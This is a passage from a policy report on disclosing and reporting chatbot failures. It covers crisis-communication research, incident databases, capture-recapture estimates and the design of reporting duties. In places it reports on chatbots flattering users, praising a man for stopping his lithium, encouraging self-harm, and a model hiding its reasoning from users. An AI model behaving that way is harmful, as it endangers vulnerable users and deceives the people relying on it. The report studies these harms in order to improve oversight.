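This order makes sense because a company can act on a weak signal when a mistaken response would do little harm, but it needs strong evidence before sending the police. Armed officers can also make a suicidal person's situation more dangerous, so the police are a poor default for self-harm. An ambulance or a crisis team is usually better, if the company knows where the user is.

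OpenAI has relaxed the requirement for explicit details but kept the word "imminent", which remains a problem. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had predicted it perfectly could not have called it imminent. A drafter could replace the word with "serious and credible", but more referrals would then turn out to be wrong.

People who fear a referral may also avoid confiding in a chatbot, or learn to present real plans as fiction. The best evidence on this concerns therapists. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared US states over time and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws were followed by about 5% more homicides. He suggested that patients may avoid treatment or stop talking openly, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. State-level data cannot show which of these happened or rule out every other difference between the states, and the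 finding may not apply to chatbots because using one is not a course of treatment. The result is still a good reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

Banning users without reporting them also has drawbacks. OpenAI's ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT through another account, which the company was not watching. Users who know that the worst consequence is a closed account have little reason to fear detection, and a user in despair may experience a ban as another rejection.

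On this evidence, a law should require companies to notify the police only of serious and credible threats to other people, and to offer human help to users who are a danger to themselves. It should also require companies to keep a written record of each case in which reviewers seriously considered a referral but decided against it, with the reasons and the name of the person who decided. Device makers already have to keep a similar file when they conclude that an injury was not reportable. If someone then dies, the company should have to send the regulator that record and the chatbot's replies within days. Under these rules, British Columbia would not have had to sue to find out whether OpenAI's leaders had overruled their staff in the Tumbler Ridge case.

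## What research says about admitting a failure early

Disclosure laws would matter less if companies gained by admitting their failures unprompted. Public relations researchers have tested whether they do for decades, mostly by asking people to read about a scandal and rate those responsible. Participants generally rate a company more favourably when it breaks its own bad news than when somebody else does. The evidence from share prices is more mixed, and neither kind of evidence covers companies that keep quiet about failures that never become public.

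### Matching the response to the blame

The best-known theory in this field is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs began developing in the 1990s. It starts from the idea that people look for someone to blame when something goes wrong, and that a company's reputation suffers more the more they blame it. Coombs sorts crises into three groups:

- **Victim:** people barely blame the company, as after a natural disaster or when a stranger tampers with its product.
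- **Accidental:** people blame it a little, as after a technical fault.
- **Intentional:** people blame it heavily. Despite the name, this group includes harm from human error as well as deliberate misconduct.

A history of similar failures makes any crisis more damaging, as does a record of treating people badly.

Under the theory, a company should accept about as much responsibility as people already assign to it. It can deny a false rumour and make excuses for an accident, but after a serious fault of its own, it should apologise or compensate people. A full apology for an accident costs more than an excuse and does no more for the company's reputation. It can also make people suspect the accident was worse than they had thought.

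In the invented lithium case, the company would want people to see the update as a technical fault rather than human error. It would therefore have a reason to describe the training process at length and say little about who approved the release, which is roughly what several AI companies have done. But Coombs puts the duty to tell people how to protect themselves ahead of reputation. The lithium company would therefore have to tell users to call a doctor if they had stopped taking their medication.

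William Benoit's image repair theory is mainly a catalogue of what the accused say. The lithium company could deny that the chatbot gave the advice, or evade responsibility by pointing to terms of use that rule out medical questions. It could also play down the harm by noting how few users stopped their pills, promise to correct the fault, or apologise. The catalogue is useful for analysing a company's statement, but it does not predict which response will work.

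Tests of Coombs's theory have had mixed results. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. The correlation between how far people blamed an organisation and how well they thought of it was −0.54, while the correlation between its response strategy and its reputation was only 0.23. Squaring these figures shows that blame is associated with about 29% of the variation in reputation, and the response with about 5%. A well-chosen statement helps, but much less than not being at fault. In *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that his theory has limits and that other approaches are sometimes a better guide.

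### Breaking the news first

Trial lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side can, a tactic called "stealing thunder". Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied it to companies in an experiment published in 2005. Participants found a company more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when another party did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

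The best recent estimate of the effect comes from *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024). In the main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about an anti-corruption politician, presented as real, whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. He returned the money in every version of the story, but the researchers varied who revealed the donation and what he said about it.

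| What participants read | Average trustworthiness rating, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed the donation | 3.76 |
| The politician revealed it | 4.75 |
| He also explained why he was coming forward | 5.63 |
| He also explained how his team had found the problem | 5.73 |

The researchers then combined this experiment with five others that they had not published separately, some of them about a negligent doctor. Including these makes the estimate more believable, because researchers often don't publish disappointing results. Across 1,573 students in Canada and Spain, confessing first had small effects, with correlations of 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise. Explaining the confession raised trustworthiness and credibility a little further but did not affect expertise.

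The added explanations contained almost no new facts about the offence. A chatbot company could likewise gain some trust by announcing a fault on the first day and explaining how it found it, even if the cause was still unknown. This possibility weakens the common excuse that a company must finish its investigation before it tells anyone. However, the explanations in these experiments were flattering to the culprit. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that a culprit who confessed only because an employee was about to go public might gain nothing by saying so. A company in that position therefore has a reason not to mention the whistleblower.

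Several studies have looked at when the tactic fails. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage to companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. The Korean study *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) began by collecting the views of 286 people, some of whom distrusted self-disclosure as selfish. It stresses the need for good follow-up action. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found no sign that repairing the damage changed the effect, so the importance of follow-up may depend on the audience or the offence. Culture may matter too. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in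 Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well everywhere.

In *Implications of stealing thunder*, an experiment with 168 participants, organisations that disclosed a crisis themselves had a better reputation when they expressed sadness than when they gave only the facts. Tone made no difference when someone else had revealed the crisis.

*Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) found that after an organisation had disclosed its own crisis, participants paid less attention to later negative publicity, and what they did notice did less harm to the organisation's reputation. The paper presents this as a reason for organisations to disclose, but it should worry anyone who wants disclosure to inform people. Suppose the lithium company announces that its chatbot has been "too agreeable", and a week later a newspaper reports that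 the chatbot praised people for stopping their medication. Readers who think they already know the story may skip an article that could have prompted them to see a doctor.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

Most of these experiments measure what people say after reading for a few minutes about a politician or company they have no connection with. The man who stopped taking lithium would have much more at stake, and a regular ChatGPT user has habits and saved conversations that make it inconvenient to leave. People's stated intentions are also a useful but imperfect guide to what they will do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, mostly about health and other personal habits. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour then changed by 0.36, a little over half as much.

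If something similar holds here, a small improvement in trust would have a very small effect on how many customers stay. Ma and Zhan found that the link between blame and reputation was stronger in some scenarios than in others, and that the benefit of matching the response to the crisis depended on both the scenario and the kind of people recruited. A result about a politician's donation may therefore not carry over to a chatbot's medical advice, which makes it a weak basis for a company's decisions.

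### What investors do

Studies of share prices avoid some of these problems because investors risk real money. Researchers usually run an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement. If a share that usually matches the market falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its "abnormal return" is −3%.

In 2009, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu studied recalls between 1996 and 2007 by companies regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies that had acted proactively on complaints lost more market value than those that had been more passive. The researchers attribute this to investors taking swift action as a sign that the problem was serious and would be expensive.

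Another plausible explanation is that companies act fastest when the hazard is worst, in which case their shares would have fallen anyway once the facts came out. An event study covering a few days cannot easily separate the effect of the hazard on the share price from the effect of acting quickly.

Other studies suggest that voluntary recalls do less damage. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, analysed 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015, tracking long-term returns as well as the immediate reaction. According to Texas A&M (2017), where two of the researchers worked, voluntary recalls, subsequent remedial efforts and brand advertising all reduced the long-term damage, while promotional advertising made it worse. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, which examined 29 recalls by listed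 Chinese companies, found that passive recalls were associated with larger losses than proactive ones, even in the short term, but its sample is too small to settle much. The car study has a larger sample, although carmakers that recall voluntarily may simply be better run.

Early disclosure can improve trust and still cost the company money. Customers use it to judge the company's honesty, while investors use it to estimate how much the failure will cost. Chen and colleagues measured the first few days, when investors have just learned of the expense. Any gain from keeping customers would come later, and an executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price may not wait for it. Managers may also suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and harming their job prospects, a motive Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) discuss in their review of recall research.

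Rolling back a chatbot update is much easier than repairing cars, so most of the expected cost of a chatbot fault would come from lost users, regulators and lawsuits. At a company as large as Alphabet, a faulty chatbot update might not noticeably move the share price.

### Whom people blame when AI fails

In crises involving AI, it is less obvious whom to blame. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them and how the media covered them. They concluded that several familiar response strategies can still work. Because there were so few cases and the companies chose their own responses, the review cannot show which strategy caused better coverage.

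*When Algorithms Fail*, a set of eight experiments published in 2021, found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. The study attributes this to people seeing less of a mind behind the algorithm's error and so holding it less responsible. But the advantage shrank or disappeared if the algorithm seemed human, learned from data, interacted with the customer or did a task that called for judgment. All four conditions apply to a chatbot that congratulates a man on stopping his lithium.

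*Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*, a YouGov survey of more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, found that 54% thought the company using a chatbot should take most of the blame for inaccurate information, while 26% chose its developer and 3% the customer. In the lithium case, the pharmacy chain would suffer most of the reputational damage for an update it did not make, while the developer, which knows most about the fault, would have less to lose by staying silent.

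People blame the user much more when they consider a particular conversation. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often criticised the person talking to the AI, for example for not walking away or switching to another model. Others blamed the developer. Opinions were also divided in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots. In a scenario about a model that hid its reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some felt that a disclaimer about possible errors was the company's way of deflecting blame.

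Information about the developer can take some of this blame off the user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. If the lithium company stayed silent, the man might seem merely foolish for taking medical advice from a chatbot. People would probably judge him more kindly once they knew about the update. In the same experiments, participants judged a developer that had skipped safety evaluations about as harshly as one that had ignored the results for profit. A company that avoids testing so that it has nothing to disclose would gain little sympathy if people found out.

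Blame also affects compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some to the AI. A chatbot has no money, so any share of fault that jurors would have given it has to go to someone else. In places where people who were mostly at fault for their own injury recover nothing, even a modest shift towards the user could bar the user's claim. However, in earlier research that the study cites, people held both developers and users morally responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

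A chatbot-generated apology such as "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" is a poor way to accept responsibility because it is unclear whether "I" means the code, the programmer or the company. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared different kinds of chatbot apology, distinguished between these three when they considered who was at fault.

One company's AI failure can hurt its competitors. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, argues that people tend to blame the AI first and then lose trust in other AI systems. They also judge companies more harshly for exaggerating what their AI could do. If he is right, every developer has some reason to want its rivals to keep quiet about their failures, and the industry may disclose less than the public would want.

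### When honesty pays

The experiments on stealing thunder mostly compare a company that confesses with one that somebody else exposes. A company deciding what to do about a hidden fault has a third possibility, which is that nobody ever finds out. If *D* is the damage to its reputation from disclosing, *E* the damage from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure, disclosure pays only when:

*p* > *D* / *E*

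If disclosing a failure does 80% as much damage as having someone else expose it, the company gains by disclosing only when the chance of exposure is above 80%. If disclosing does half as much damage, the chance has to be above 50%. The ratio for chatbots is unknown, but the small effects in the pooled experiments suggest that it is closer to 80% than to 50%.

This helps explain why companies reacted within days to offensive replies that anyone could see, such as Grok's posts on X. For harmful advice in private chats, the chance of exposure may be only a few per cent, so a company concerned about its reputation has a reason to fix the fault and say nothing. People seem to give more credit for confessing something that would probably have stayed hidden, according to research that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite. But that credit would have to outweigh all the damage from the confession,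 because the company would probably have suffered none by staying silent.

A law can give companies more reason to disclose failures by making exposure more likely, for example through outside access to their records, or by increasing the penalties for concealment. It may also reduce the credit companies get for honesty, since people have less reason to admire a disclosure that the law required. That tradeoff is reasonable because a user who has stopped taking lithium needs the warning whether or not it makes the company look good.

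Public pressure alone does not produce informative disclosure. Journal of Management Studies' *How do companies respond to public attention* describes a study of environmental disclosures by more than 600 companies from 2008 to 2019. Companies that received more public attention were more selective, reporting impacts that were relatively mild compared with the damage they actually caused. An AI company under similar pressure could publish many reports of odd behaviour in tests but few of harm to users.

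A rule should therefore specify the facts that a company would prefer to omit, such as how many people received the bad advice and whether an outside complaint revealed the fault. Regulators should also be wary of judging a notice by how much trust it inspires, because a reassuring notice may earn trust but leave people thinking they don't need to do anything. For the lithium update, a better test would be how many of the users who had stopped their medication called a doctor after reading the notice.

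## What public incident databases catch and miss

Several organisations keep public databases of AI failures, and these databases don't depend on a company's willingness to disclose. Most entries begin as news stories, so the databases preserve cases that became public but are a poor measure of how much harm chatbots cause.

### From a news story to an entry

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its founder, McGregor (2026), says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in late 2018. Anyone can submit a report, but few people do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors forwarded articles they had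 come across.

Human editors then decide whether to create an entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks them to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The AI need not be the main cause, but the harm must be one that would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. A false or offensive chatbot reply does not qualify unless it has some consequence, such as a user relying on it or suffering psychological injury. So the woman who ignored the chatbot's advice about her blood-pressure tablets would probably not get an incident entry, even though her case seems to fit the database's basic definition of near harm.

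Editors add later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing entry. They can classify a separate event as a "variant" if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. The database held about 1,600 incidents in 2026, up from just over 750 in September 2024.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because it is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, summarize it, and check it against existing entries for duplicates. The system collects articles for only four days after an event, so a story about a lawsuit months later can appear as a second incident. By September 2026, the OECD site listed about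 17,000 incidents and hazards.

AIAAIC, an independent repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also covers controversies about AI and automation, so it includes disputes in which nobody has shown concrete harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk, cause and severity. Because both use the same incidents, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

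Chatbots account for a modest share of entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, of which 11 (7%) are in a group covering chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. One of the 11 concerns an AI-generated video. Chatbots also appear in other groups, such as cases where lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, so their total share is higher. About half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

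### What a rise in incidents means

Reported incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed that for all of 2024, according to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. This could mean that AI became more dangerous, but the count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

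Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later. If the harm per conversation and the share of incidents recorded had stayed the same, recorded ChatGPT incidents would have more than doubled in that year.

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny of AI. The OECD found that incidents had become more visible in the news but made up a smaller share of all AI news, as would be expected if journalists were writing more about AI in general.

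Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton's roundups cover 101 new entries for August to October 2025 and 108 for the next three months. Judging by the numbering, 109 were added from February to April 2026, before the jump to 148. At least 15 of those 148 entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched local coverage and worked backwards through older cases. Without those 15, the increase would have been 22% instead of 36%. At least eight of the 11 entries in the chatbot group describe events from 2024 or 2025, so they are weak evidence of whether chatbots became more harmful that summer.

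Some of the rise probably reflects more harm. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. General press interest in AI would not easily explain such different trends. But dividing the 50% rise precisely among these causes would require knowing how many people used each system and what share of the harm reached the database.

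An invented example shows how much the missing share matters. Recorded incidents double while use triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 10 | 6.7 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 10% | 5% |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 100 | 133 |

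The recorded rate falls by a third. If the database caught the same share of incidents in both years, the chatbot became safer. But if journalists lost interest and the share halved, as in the table, the actual rate rose by a third.

Mengesha and colleagues tried a real version of this calculation for the United States, asking how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with users seeking support.

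| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |

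The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, while OECD entries rose almost tenfold. They also estimate that the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Those percentages are probably far too high, because they rely on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. The direction of the change is more believable, but the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

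### How cases get lost

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass before it appears in a database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and a match with its definitions. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would appear in the database.

The case of the man who stopped taking lithium would probably drop out at the second stage, because the hospital would treat his relapse without asking about a chatbot. His sister's complaint to the help desk is private, so it would not get the case into a database. If she posted the conversation online, editors could accept the post if they had no better evidence, but she would be publishing her brother's medical history. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that surveys and company data are needed to capture private harms like his.

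The incidents that reach the databases tend to be dramatic. At least eight of the 11 entries in the chatbot group concern a killing, another kind of attack, a suicide or a suicide attempt. The databases also overrepresent English-language news. The Kosovo cases had received little or no attention from media outside the country, and similar searches elsewhere would probably find more.

Near misses are even less likely to appear, since people rarely tell a journalist about advice they ignored. The databases also mostly exclude defects found in testing. If a researcher showed that the hypothetical update had made harmful replies more common, the AI Incident Database would normally file the study as an "issue" rather than an incident until someone could identify a victim.

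News stories also rarely explain what went wrong inside the model. Reporters could quote GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but it took a disclosure from OpenAI to show that a new training signal had contributed to it. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of entries for incidents since 2023, often because scam victims never learned which tool the scammer had used.

### Whether classifiers agree

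There is little evidence on how consistently people and software classify these incidents. For one set of categories in the AI Incident Database, two annotators classify every incident independently and colleagues review their work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some misclassifications are likely to remain. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own software with a panel of people on two questions. The software's answers fell within the range of disagreement among the panelists, but the test was too small to establish that the software and the panel were equivalent.

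*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three AI models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, mostly of security risks, or mark them as fitting none. It treats a case as uncertain when the models could not converge on an answer. It describes its counts of social harms, which are based on 342 AIAAIC entries that read like news summaries, as less reliable than its counts of security problems. A regulator using such counts should publish the rate of disagreement between the models beside them.

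### The OECD's common form

Better reporting forms would solve part of the problem. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible fields from four existing systems to 29, which governments could use for voluntary or mandatory reports.

| Group | Fields | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Incident details | 9 | **title, description, AI's role, submitter, supporting material**; date, country, system and version, companies involved |
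| Harm | 4 | **severity, type of harm**; amount of harm, misuse |
| People and planet | 3 | who was affected, human rights, AI principles |
| Economic context | 4 | industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data | 1 | any link to training data |
| Model | 3 | any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between systems |
| Task | 2 | what the system does, how autonomous it is |
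| Other | 3 | action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

Only the seven fields in bold are mandatory. A short form encourages people to report, and the man's sister could complete those fields. But a company could also complete them without giving the date, the chatbot's name or version, or the number of people affected. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a form for companies would need to make at least those details mandatory. The OECD intends to accept reports from the public through its monitor, but was still developing that process when it described its methodology.

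### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can find faults before anyone is hurt, which would cover cases that news-based databases miss. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It has three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing.
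- Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including safety problems, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.
- A shared centre would pass each report to all the companies it might concern.

The third part matters because several models can have the same flaw. If a researcher found that one chatbot praised people for stopping their medication, the centre could alert other developers with similarly trained models and the pharmacy chains that used those models. The developers could then fix the problem before the researcher published the details.

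The proposal would not replace a company's duty to report. Researchers can test the current chatbot, but they usually cannot see who received its advice or rerun a version the developer has withdrawn. Without a deadline for publication, a developer could also accept a report and do nothing.

### A government database

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably run by NIST, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers and the public could all report, and could keep their identities confidential. The case for it is that a government can protect trade secrets and fund the work permanently, whereas the existing databases depend on the organisations behind them and mostly capture incidents that reach the news. Companies might also be more willing to report to NIST because it does not punish them.

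It is doubtful that companies would willingly report incidents. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would share incidents with his database, but after eight years few had. He blames product liability, since a company's account of a harm can be used against it in court. A confidential hub would reduce this fear only if the law also barred its reports from being used in lawsuits, which would make it harder for victims to prove their claims. *AI Incidents* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2025) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, so that the record would not depend entirely on companies' goodwill.

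Politics is another obstacle. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have institutions and broad support. That database may be the easiest to create, but it would leave out the lithium case and most other harm from chatbot advice. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including hazards and adverse events, and create a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary reports.

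Public databases would still be useful if reporting became mandatory. The reports companies file under the EU's AI Act and the American state laws are mostly confidential, and those laws exclude many operators and harms. Volunteers can also record an allegation that a company disputes, as consumers can on SaferProducts.gov.

Regulators could also use a public database to estimate how many incidents companies fail to report. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture, which compares two incomplete lists of the same kind of event. Suppose companies report 50 serious incidents, a public database lists 60, and 10 appear on both:

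estimated total = 50 × 60 / 10 = 300

Together, the two lists contain 100 different incidents, so about 200 would be missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. If companies mainly reported cases that journalists had already found, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. For the same reason, the method would not work well with the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, which draw on much of the same news.

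## Choosing what to report, when and to whom

Public databases depend on what journalists and volunteers happen to find. A legal duty could add cases that only the company knows about, if the law is specific enough to follow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a duty to report serious incidents into four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Across the 20 jurisdictions, it found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence, and two of them originated in the EU.

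Wei and Heim offer a longer list of seven design choices, based on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The choices are the system's purpose; who sends and receives reports; whether the system covers safety, security or rights; how close an event must come to causing harm; whether reporting is compulsory; whether reporters can stay anonymous; and what happens after a report arrives. Anyone drafting a disclosure duty for chatbots also has to decide how strong the link between the chatbot and the harm must be, and when to tell users.

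### What the duty is for

A reporting duty can serve to warn people at risk, help the industry learn, or hold companies responsible. Because learning and accountability call for opposite designs, Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each.

The usual model for learning from incidents is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from aviation workers. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied it with much less success, as only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that this kind of system would suit AI, where companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

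Evidence from data breaches gives some support to the case for accountability. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes combining the purposes in one national framework, with the same minimum standards for mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Dixon and Frase point to American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and states collected data that nobody could combine. Their plan could be compatible with Wei and Heim's if all reports went into one database but only the mandatory ones could lead to enforcement.

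For chatbots, warning users should come first, because it is the only one of these purposes that helps someone who has already stopped taking their medication on a chatbot's advice.

### Who has to report

A reporting duty could fall on developers, because there are few of them, they have money and they can fix the model, or on operators, because they hear about problems first. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A pharmacy chain would therefore hear from the lithium patient's sister before the model's developer did, but only the developer could test the model properly. Both should have to report, and one joint report could be enough, as it can be for consumer products.

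Reporting rules for small operators need more thought. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes reviewers' concern that detailed reporting would burden businesses that deploy other companies' AI. It suggests that a dedicated reporting system for AI should cover general types of failure and leave industry-specific details to existing schemes. An exemption for small operators is also possible, but it would do little good for deaths and serious injuries, because a small operator will have few to report and they are just as serious as a large company's.

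Open-weight models are harder to cover because their developers publish the weights for anyone to run, and afterwards cannot see the conversations or withdraw the model. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies adapting a model can weaken its safety features, and that these companies are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. A workable rule would require whoever offers the chatbot to the public to report injuries. The original developer would have to publish a warning and a corrected version if it learned of a fault in its own release. Nobody would report on a copy that someone runs privately at home.

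### Which harms count

Proposals differ most on how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and keep other reporting voluntary. They argue that a broad or ambiguous duty discourages participation or fills the system with poor data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would instead extend the EU's Article 73 to incidents of all types. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET's follow-up work goes further and favours compulsory reporting of every incident and near miss.

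The best argument for a broad duty is that small harms add up. If a chatbot talked a million people into slightly worse loans, no single case would justify a report. A broad duty would also cover harms that regulators rarely see. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK's technology department risked missing harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, among other incidents, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. But a million separate reports about loans would be useless, so smaller harms are better reported as statistics, with individual reports kept for deaths and serious injuries.

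Whatever the threshold, companies will look for ways to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that did not require companies to report a data breach if the data was encrypted. Some companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches. A chatbot law that exempted "misuse" would create a similar loophole, since OpenAI has already argued in the Raine case that the user broke its terms.

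The law must also define the link between the chatbot and the harm. The table gives four possible standards.

| The company reports if | Best argument for this standard | Problem with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| the chatbot was the main cause | companies rarely get blamed for harm they did not cause | a person nearly always acts on the reply, so few cases qualify |
| the harm would probably not have happened without it | it matches the ordinary idea of a cause | nobody can know whether the man would have kept taking lithium |
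| the chatbot may have contributed | the company can report before it investigates | some reports will describe coincidences |
| the person had recently used the chatbot | anyone can apply it | with a billion users, it covers a vast number of unrelated illnesses |

The third standard, which medical device law already uses, is the most practical. A drafter could make it more precise by requiring a "plausible link" with three conditions: the user discussed the relevant decision or state of mind with the chatbot, the chatbot encouraged it or failed to respond safely, and such a reply could foreseeably lead to the kind of harm that followed. The lithium case meets all three conditions, but it would not if the man had only asked the chatbot for a soup recipe.

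The proposals divide more predictably over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies should report them through voluntary channels. The forum represents large developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that developers will not volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and concludes that some disclosure has to be compulsory. The record of the railways' voluntary scheme supports this view. Wei and Heim think either approach could work, provided that nobody punishes a company for reporting an event that did no harm.

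The number of near misses limits what a law can require. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for each harmful event. At that ratio, a company with 50 serious injuries a year would have 15,000 near misses. It could reasonably count these and describe a few, but a full report on each would take staff away from work on the injuries.

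### When the deadline starts and how long it lasts

Proposed deadlines and their precedents range from a day to a few weeks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest. Dixon and Frase cite cybersecurity rules that give American banks 36 hours and credit unions 72.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines are often set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause, which leads to unreliable reports. This is a good argument against requiring a complete account within three days, but a much weaker one against requiring a first report in which the company can answer "unknown". Wei and Heim consider a phased reporting duty suitable for severe incidents, with a report soon after discovery and the findings later.

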